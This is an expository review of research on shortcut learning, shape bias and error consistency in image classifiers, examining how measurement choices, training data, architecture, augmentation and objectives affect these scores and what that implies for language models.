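# Effects of data scale and training objective on shape bias and error consistency in vision models, and what they imply for language models

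## What shortcuts are and how vision models are trained

Image classifiers are programs that name the object in a picture. Since 2012 the best have been deep neural networks, which now match or beat people on ordinary photographs. A network can be as accurate as people and still recognize objects differently, so vision researchers use two measures to look for differences. Shape bias is measured on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It is the fraction of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Error consistency is how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement their accuracies predict. It is 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly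 the same images.

A model can come close to people on shape bias while remaining far from them on error consistency. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, has a shape bias of 21% and an error consistency with people of 0.21. ViT-22B, a far larger network that Google trained on about 4 billion images, has a shape bias of 87% but an error consistency of only 0.26. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports both pairs of figures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have a shape bias of 96% and an error consistency with one another of 0.43. ViT-22B therefore closes almost nine tenths of the gap between ResNet-50 and people in shape bias, but less than a quarter of the gap in error consistency. Yet it names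 80% of distorted images correctly, compared with 72% for people who see each image for a fifth of a second. Its error consistency is no longer the best score, since Wolff and colleagues reached 0.37 with a different model by blurring the test images, without retraining, but that is still below the 0.43 between people.

These numbers could mean that better training reduces the networks' old defects, or that the networks still work differently from humans despite their humanlike scores. The answer also matters for language models, which developers train first on very broad text and then on much narrower data.

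### Shortcuts

The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger labeled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken by the water, its closest label was "mammal". The obvious explanation is that the tagger had learned to use grass as evidence for cows.

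Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so keep the background nearly constant. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animals at those sites on other days, and 41% at nine new sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double. Background clutter was therefore only part of the problem. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site.

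A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when the cue it uses no longer coincides with the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arrives at this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit even the training images. Some fit them but fail on new images of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both sets of images but, unlike the intended rule, fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data, such as blurred photographs or cows on beaches.

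The usual test of a classifier cannot catch a shortcut. Developers randomly split one collection of images, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If cows stand on grass in the training images, they also stand on grass in the test images, so a model that detects grass instead of cows still scores well.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with the toy problem of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this perfectly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network could not have learned from these pictures which rule was intended. A person would go by shape. A simple network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved to other corners.

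The goal of training is a rule *f* with a low average penalty, E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], where X is an image, Y is its label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, and the average is taken over the training distribution. If two rules give the same answers on nearly all images from that distribution, their average penalties are nearly equal, however much they disagree on other images. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, many rules can therefore be near-optimal, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found that even the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting state, can determine which shortcut the network learns.

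Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cow photographs show grass. A rule that requires grass to answer "cow" would miss at most ten of them, and a large network can memorize those ten. Grass alone would not distinguish cows from sheep and horses, so the network more likely learns a combination such as grass and a brown-and-white hide, neither of which is the shape of a cow. This is an example of narrow supervision, which means training on a limited set of examples and labels that several different rules fit equally well.

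D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a worse case, in which relying on the wrong cue gives a better score than relying on the right one. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, some of which may not have been visible in the photograph, so ignoring them would have lowered accuracy. More photographs from the same clinics would not help there, whereas a modest number of well-chosen beach photographs might help with the cows.

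When several rules score equally well, Geirhos and colleagues say that the one a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, training objective, and optimization procedure. The standard optimization procedure favours simple rules, and the standard classification loss puts little pressure on the network to learn other cues once a simple one suffices. They also concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on who is judging. In medicine, for example, one may well want a model that processes images differently from people.

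### Training objectives

A neural network is a long calculation with millions to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a penalty from its output, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The training objective is the quantity this process optimizes, such as how accurately the network labels images, matches images with text, or reconstructs images.

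In supervised training, the network learns to give each image the right label, which for ImageNet is one of 1,000 categories. It outputs a probability for each category, and the penalty is large when the correct one gets a low probability. The label is the only feedback. A photograph of a cow by a fence under a stormy sky is labeled only with its category, and the network can use any feature that separates that category from the other 999.

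Contrastive self-supervision needs no human labels, because the target comes from the data. The computer makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and the objective rewards it for making lists from the same photograph similar and lists from different photographs dissimilar. To get a model that names objects, researchers usually then train a small classifier on top of the network, using labelled images. Not all self-supervised models are contrastive. Some fill in hidden parts of an image, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) builds on a method in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network.

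Image-text training uses captions in place of category labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network encodes the images and another encodes the texts. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives over a billion false pairings per step. CLIP can then classify images without further training by comparing each image with a short caption for each class name and picking the closest caption. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Captions also mention far more than a fixed list of categories can. Training on an image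 captioned "a cow on the beach" rewards the model partly for encoding the cow and partly for encoding the beach.

Generative training teaches a network to produce images. A diffusion model, the most common type, learns to remove random noise that has been added to images, guided by a text description. It can also classify images. Jaini and colleagues add noise to a test image, have the model restore it once for each class under the prompt "A bad photo of a ⟨class⟩", and choose the class whose restoration is closest to the original. In effect, they choose the class *y* that maximizes *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the image *x* given that class, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates *p*(*y* | *x*) directly. Generative classifiers are attractive because they have to account for the whole image, while a supervised network can rely on one telling cue and ignore the rest.

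### Dataset sizes and architectures

Training sets for these models span more than three orders of magnitude.

| Training data | Images | Training signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 categories | Radford and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | about 21,000 categories | Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* |
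| JFT, first version | 300 million | labels | Siméoni and colleagues |
| CLIP's web data | 400 million | accompanying text | Radford and colleagues |
| DINOv3's Instagram images | 1.689 billion | none (self-supervised) | *UltraBench 2* (2026) |
| JFT, extended version | about 4 billion | 30,000 semi-automatic labels | Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |

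Some reported figures are larger, but they often count every time a network saw an image, including repeats. ViT-22B went through its 4 billion images about three times, for a total of nearly 12 billion viewings. The figures above 40 billion that Siméoni and colleagues give for recent image-text models probably count repeats too.

Most vision models are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 applies the same small filters at every position in the image, then combines the results over increasingly large regions. This makes it hard for the network to use an object's location, so a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the star-and-moon problem. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and can combine information from any of them, starting in the first layer. ViT-22B uses 256 patches of 14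 by 14 pixels. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they have to learn more from data.

ResNet-50 and ViT-22B thus differ in several ways at once. ViT-22B has a different architecture, vastly more parameters, and about 3,000 times as many training images and 30 times as many labels, and Google's researchers trained it further on ImageNet before measuring its shape bias. Isolating the effect of data or training objective requires holding the other factors constant. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) does this for one pair of objectives by training self-supervised and CLIP models on the same web data. At large scale, the self-supervised models matched CLIP on a wide range of tests, including answering questions about images, which suggests that some of the gains credited to language supervision came from the data.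 Those tests measure accuracy, though, so they don't show whether a model reaches its answers for humanlike reasons.

### Two views

The artifact view holds that shortcuts result mainly from narrow supervision and shrink as training broadens. On this view, a larger dataset helps to the extent that it is more varied. Images of cows on beaches help because a network that relies on grass to recognise cows will get them wrong, whereas another billion images of cows in meadows would not help. Broader objectives should help as well, since training on captions or whole images rewards a network for learning much that a category label leaves out. If the view is right, shape bias, accuracy on OOD data and error consistency with humans should all move towards human levels as training broadens. A model with very broad training whose errors resembled people's no more than ResNet-50's do would be strong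 evidence against it.

The persistence view is that networks keep using nonhuman features as training broadens, even when their accuracy matches that of people. Cows spend their time on grass, so a larger sample of the world will contain the same correlation. A new objective changes which features are useful, but there is no particular reason the useful ones should be those that people use. If this view is right, accuracy, and perhaps shape bias, can reach human levels while error consistency stops rising well below 0.43. The view would be false if error consistency kept rising with broader training until a model agreed with people as well as they agree with each other.

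Overlapping groups of researchers have supported both views. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut opportunities were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. Four of those researchers also worked on Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 52 models, in which larger training sets in many cases made models' errors more like people's.

The views are not exact opposites, and neither error consistency nor shape bias tests them cleanly. A feature that people do not use is a shortcut only if it fails somewhere. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with better-than-human accuracy must use such features, so it would have low error consistency with people without necessarily relying on shortcuts. Shape bias compares only shape and texture, so a network could follow shape over texture every time and still rely on background cues such as grass.

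Under the artifact view, most of the risk that a language model learns shortcuts comes from narrow stages of training, such as fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset, and broad pretraining should reduce that risk. Under the persistence view, shortcuts should survive broad pretraining too.

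## How shape bias is measured and what it misses

The measure of shape bias comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. The usual account was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Other findings suggested that they rely on texture. For example, networks that see only small patches of an image do surprisingly well on ImageNet.

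The researchers first removed texture by showing silhouettes and edge drawings to people and networks. The networks did much worse than people, but this may have been because they had trained only on photographs and such images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore turned to cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

### The cue-conflict experiment

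The images are made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and airplane, and 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures are typically patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects are often pictures of many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly, because a network cannot classify an image by a texture it does not recognise.

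Style transfer then combines a photograph with a texture image. It uses a trained network to extract features from both, then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the new image has the photograph's features in the same places and the texture image's features in the same combinations, regardless of location. The texture therefore covers the background as well as the object.

Some papers, such as Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 52 models, report 1,280 of these images, and others, such as Wolff and colleagues' paper, report 1,200. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, which gives 1,280. In 16 of the pairings, the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. Those 80 images contain no conflict, so the researchers showed them to participants but left them out of the score, which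 leaves 1,200.

Ten people took the main test. Each trial began with a small square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but the appendix gives 200, which fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds.) The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

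When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and three older networks, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, did so 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% of the time, respectively. Ten other people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten, told to go by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

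Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the networks' texture bias came from their architecture or from ImageNet. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They chose a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network wouldn't score well just by learning one method's quirks. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with the same architecture. They concluded that the bias came from the training data.

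They also checked that small patches were no longer enough to classify the repainted pictures. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The same kind of network, trained on the repainted pictures, did so for only 10% of them.

### Calculating the score

For a model that makes S shape choices and T texture choices,

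shape bias = S / (S + T)

All other answers drop out of the calculation. Two invented models show how much this can matter on the 1,200 images:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape choices | 120 | 90 |
| Texture choices | 480 | 10 |
| Other answers | 600 | 1,100 |
| Shape bias | 20% | 90% |
| Share of all images on which it names the shape | 10% | 7.5% |

Model B's shape bias is close to a human's, but it names the shape less often than Model A does, and barely more often than it would by guessing. A model that picked one of the 16 categories at random would name the shape on about 75 images and the texture on another 75, for a shape bias of 50%.

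*Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports a shape bias of 46.6% for an untrained AlexNet with random parameters, higher than the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues found for a trained AlexNet. The untrained network classified the shape correctly on only 5.75% of images.

As a remedy, Doshi and colleagues multiply shape bias by the share of images on which the model names the shape, and take the square root of the product. This lowers the untrained AlexNet's score to 0.164. The new score does not fully solve the problem, because the original ratio is still a factor in it. Model A scores 0.14, while Model B, which names fewer shapes, still scores higher at 0.26.

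Separate counts of shape and texture answers are more informative. Doshi and colleagues found that none of more than 100 trained networks named the shape on more than 52.5% of images. Higher shape bias came at least as much from fewer texture answers as from more shape answers. This helps explain how Wolff and colleagues could raise shape bias just by blurring the test images. A score such as ViT-22B's 87% is hard to interpret without the number of shape answers.

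The score also depends on which labels the test allows. Of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, it considers only those that belong to its 16 categories. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this restricted set with the full set for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With the restricted set, the networks' answers matched the shape on 20% of images and the texture on 30%, on average, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. With all labels allowed, their answers matched the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%.

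### Problems with the images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to how the experiment sets shape against texture.

The first is that the texture cue also carries colour and small pieces of shape. In one of their examples, a boat with a chair texture contains recognisable bits of chair, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape. This is partly a dispute about words. Geirhos and colleagues knew that a crowd of bottles contains bottle shapes, and counted it as texture because its statistics are the same across the picture. Their result shows that networks rely on local patterns more than on an object's overall outline, but not that those patterns are surface textures in the everyday sense.

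The second objection is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue fills the whole image while the shape cue occupies only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the background to white in steps. Using a procedure borrowed from studies of children, they checked whether a network's internal representation of each image was closer to that of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. With the original images, the same-shape image was closer for ResNet-50 in only 2% of cases. On a white background, this rose to slightly more than half, and the vision transformers reached 70–80%.

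Some of that could have been an artefact, since the two images with the same shape overlapped exactly, and even an untrained ResNet-50 scored high. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, every model still favoured shape more often than not. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect of the background in a larger set of 86 networks. Masking the background raised an ordinary network's score about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Much of the measured texture bias therefore depends on how much of the image the texture covers.

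The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict test with written labels, so they cannot say how large this effect was, but it would have to be very large to explain a gap between 96% and 22%.

A bigger problem with the human data is that people often cannot tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of cue-conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The study was an online survey that spread through the participants' acquaintances, so its conditions were looser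 than those in Geirhos and colleagues' laboratory, but the difference between shape and texture is large.

This suggests that participants told to go by texture may have kept answering by shape because they often could not identify the texture. People had recognised almost all of the original texture images, so the textures must have become unclear when style transfer combined them with objects. Geirhos and colleagues instead took the shape answers to mean that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape.

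### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Even a perfect set of conflict images would measure only which cue decides a model's answer when two cues disagree (preference), not how much its accuracy on ordinary images falls when one cue is missing (dependence). For example, a network might call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, but still recognise ordinary cats with blurred fur from their outlines.

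Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on each cue by weakening one at a time. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph, so four people saw each version. The image again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but participants chose from written category names in alphabetical order and could also answer "not clear".

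The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

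The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed from the images, but only 28% when local shapes were scrambled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. People were also most sensitive to the loss of local shape, though far less than ResNet-50, and CLIP's sensitivity was nearly identical to theirs.

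The choice of photographs weakens that conclusion. The researchers picked the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the results may not hold for ordinary images. They also counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 50%. The pattern held when they accepted the most probable category instead, with ResNet-50 keeping 36% when local shape was disrupted and 84% when texture was suppressed.

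The seams between shuffled pieces are a more serious problem. In a control test, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8 × 8 grid onto photographs without moving any pieces. ResNet-50's score fell to 54%, compared with 7% when they did move the pieces. Seams alone accounted for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods introduce such artefacts and reduce a cue without eliminating it. They add that some modern training recipes alter images in ways that resemble the shuffling, which could help those networks on the test. They caution that brief exposures and a short list of categories may not reflect how people see in everyday life.

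Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object to the comparison itself. Accuracy may fall more under shuffling because the network depends more on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. To separate the two, they describe every image with the same hand-designed measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

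damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

They replaced shuffling with a smooth warping that leaves no seams, and used blur to suppress texture. When they compared blurred and warped images with similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which again suggests that the networks rely on texture.

This result also leaves open whether ImageNet networks depend more on texture or on local shape. Blur also damages shape, and it reduced Jiang and colleagues' two measures of preserved shape to 0.79 and 0.57, where 1 means no damage. Their damage score reflects only what the hand-designed measurements detect, which may not be what a network uses. They also changed the method of disrupting shape, so matching the damage may not be the only reason for the reversal. They limit their claim to the alterations they tested.

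### Testing shape and texture separately

Another approach is to measure how well a model uses each cue, without making the cues compete. Kim and colleagues built the REFINED-BIAS test to do this. Its 6,000 images cover ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, and agreement between them rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

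Kim and colleagues also score models differently. For each image, they find where the model ranks the correct label among all its labels, then average the reciprocals of these ranks across images. A correct label in first place counts 1, and one in hundredth place counts 1/100. This gives separate scores for shape and texture, so a model can do well or badly on both. When they turn the two scores into a ratio, the texture share for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

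That near balance depends on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues report mixed preference results when they include categories without a distinctive shape or texture. White contours are also about as unfamiliar to a network as the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had set aside. Kim and colleagues answer that convolutional networks recognise their images far more often than the cue-conflict ones, getting 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right. They accept that contours may not convey an object's depth and that the texture images may still contain some shape. Because each image contains only one cue, the test cannot show which cue a network would follow if the two conflicted.

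Doshi and colleagues test shape alone, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. Ignoring texture does not help, because both pictures contain the same pieces. Networks limited to small patches scored between 1% and 6%, which suggests that a model cannot succeed by examining the joins between pieces. ResNet-50 scored 17%, while the best models approached the human score.

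Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The same was true of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The new score also predicted much better whether a network relies on the object or on its background (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias). Doshi and colleagues note that their test covers only whole-object arrangements, and only the kinds of picture their image generator can produce. The test is also small, with 72 pairs.

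### Which of the original conclusions hold

ImageNet-trained convolutional networks do mostly classify cue-conflict images by texture, while people mostly classify them by shape. The exact percentages are less informative because they change with the background and the permitted labels.

The claim that training data cause the bias also holds, although architecture matters too. The four original networks all learned from ImageNet, yet their shape bias ranged from 17% to 43%. Burgert and colleagues add evidence for the role of data. When they trained the same architecture on satellite images, where classes such as farmland look like textures, it became much more sensitive to the loss of texture. On most of their medical datasets, colour mattered most.

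Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that networks rely too much on texture in object recognition generally. Their experiment could not establish this because it measured the networks' preference for texture, not their dependence on it. Later suppression tests contradict each other on this question.

The evidence is weakest for the conclusion that training on repainted pictures makes a network recognise objects by their shape. Such training does require the network to use more than small patches. A network limited to 33-by-33-pixel patches had the right category among its top five guesses for 49% of repainted pictures, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. But the anagram results suggest that the training does not teach a network how the parts of an object fit together. Both findings would fit a network that recognises medium-sized parts, such as a head or a wheel. A higher shape bias after broader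 training is therefore good evidence for the artifact view only if the model also names more shapes correctly.

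## How training data and objective change shape bias

In most published comparisons of shape bias, such as the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-22B, four possible causes vary together: the amount of data, the training objective, the architecture, and augmentation (randomly altering training images, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring them). In the few experiments that come close to changing one of these at a time, augmentation has by far the largest effect.

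### Data and model size

Dehghani and colleagues trained ViT-22B on category labels, and it reached a shape bias of 87%, so a network can score high without captions or a self-supervised objective. Whether the 4 billion training images caused the high score is unclear, because the network's transformer architecture and almost 22 billion parameters could also explain it.

SWSL, a pair of convolutional networks trained on 940 million images, is a natural comparison for ViT-22B. In their 2021 comparison of 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that large training sets brought the biggest gains in accuracy on distorted images. But their discussion of shape bias credits adversarial training and vision transformers with raising it, and does not mention large datasets. Nearly a billion images may therefore not be enough to raise shape bias much in a convolutional network trained like SWSL. ViT-22B's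 score could still be due to its architecture, its size, its extra 3 billion images or its 30,000 labels.

At much smaller scales, adding training data alone makes little difference to shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on 280,000 labelled images and another on 1.5 million. The models' shape biases were 32% and 34%, respectively. ViT-22B's training set is more than 2,000 times larger than the 1.5-million-image set, so data quantity could still have an effect at that scale.

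In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested CLIP models on ImageNet photographs that annotators had marked as atypical, for example in shape or texture. Among models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from the LAION web collection, more pairs raised overall accuracy, and accuracy on atypical photographs rose only as much as the gain in overall accuracy predicted. Models trained on a different collection followed a different trend, with lower accuracy on unusual shapes. This fits the artifact view's claim that a larger dataset helps to the extent that it is more varied, but the evidence is indirect because accuracy on unusual shapes is not the same as shape bias.

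Model size may also affect shape bias. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, measured a shape bias of only 46.4% for a CLIP model with 87 million parameters, and suggest that ViT-22B's size may explain part of its much higher score. But larger CLIP models do not always score higher. Tu and colleagues compared two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs. The larger model, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54%, compared with 63% for the smaller ViT-B/32.

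That comparison also changes the patch size, which is the last number in each name and seems to matter. Of two CLIP models with the smaller "B" architecture, the one with 32-pixel patches had a shape bias of 57.5% and the one with 16-pixel patches had 47.3%. Tu and colleagues examined models that had been trained further on ImageNet. Two of these had 14-pixel patches, and the larger one had a shape bias of 51%, compared with 47% for the smaller. A larger model may therefore have a slightly higher shape bias when patch size is equal.

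Image resolution has a similar effect. In all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues tested, training CLIP further on higher-resolution images gave a shape bias 6 to 12 points lower than training it further on lower-resolution ones. A plausible explanation for both patterns is that fine detail makes texture easier to use. If so, some changes that developers make to improve accuracy, such as smaller patches and sharper images, reduce shape bias.

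### Architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolution itself causes texture bias. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions. Trained with the same settings, the attention model had a shape bias of 20.2% and the convolutional model had one of 23.2%.

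Vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks trained on the same data. Vishniakov and colleagues compared a transformer with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. The transformer had the higher shape bias both when the models were trained on ImageNet labels and when they were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, though the gap was much smaller with the image-text pairs. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) also found a higher shape bias in transformers than in a ResNet trained on the same labelled images.

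These results may differ because being able to combine distant parts of an image early on increases shape bias. In the attention network that Hermann and colleagues tested, each position could draw only on a neighbourhood 7 positions wide, much as in a convolution, whereas a standard vision transformer can relate opposite ends of an object in its first layer. However, no experiment here varied only the distance over which a network can combine information.

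Convolutional networks can learn shape when the training task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

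### Augmentation and self-supervision

Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of the image. A small crop of a cat contains fur but rarely the cat's outline, so Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping teaches networks to rely on texture. When they used a fixed centre crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept random crops and added other alterations one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

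| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
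| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

This increase reflects a real change in the network's answers, not just the way shape bias is calculated. By the end, the network named the shape more than three times as often, while the share of answers that matched neither cue barely moved, from 40% to 38%. However, ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Over the last two steps, shape bias rose by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches, which contain little texture, did not rise.

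Tuli and colleagues applied similar alterations while training a ResNet and a transformer further on ImageNet. Both became more shape-biased, and so more like people on that measure, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell.

Augmentation also complicates claims about self-supervision, because contrastive methods need altered copies of each image to work. Hermann and colleagues addressed this by giving a label-trained network the same augmentation and training as SimCLR, a contrastive method. They also tested three other objectives that do not use labels. One network predicted how far an image had been rotated. BigBiGAN learned to generate images, along with an encoder that reverses the process. Exemplar, like SimCLR, learned similar representations for altered copies of the same image, but the only alterations were cropping and conversion to greyscale.

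| Training objective for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |

SimCLR scored much higher than ordinary label training, but label training with the same augmentation scored slightly higher still. The rotation network scored higher than the standard network almost entirely because it named fewer textures, since it named the shape hardly more often. Like the SimCLR comparison, Exemplar's low score suggests that training a network to match altered copies of an image reduces texture bias only if the alterations disturb texture.

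All these networks needed a classifier trained on ImageNet labels to name objects, and that last step may itself favour texture. In a separate test, Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the shape category of cue-conflict images from its last convolutional layer. These classifiers were right 66% of the time, far more often than the network itself names the shape. A texture-biased network therefore contains much of the shape information, but its final stages make little use of it.

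The same last step limits what we can learn from more recent self-supervised models. Vishniakov and colleagues left out masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, because these models behaved like label-trained networks in preliminary tests. They note that the models' final training on ImageNet labels could explain this.

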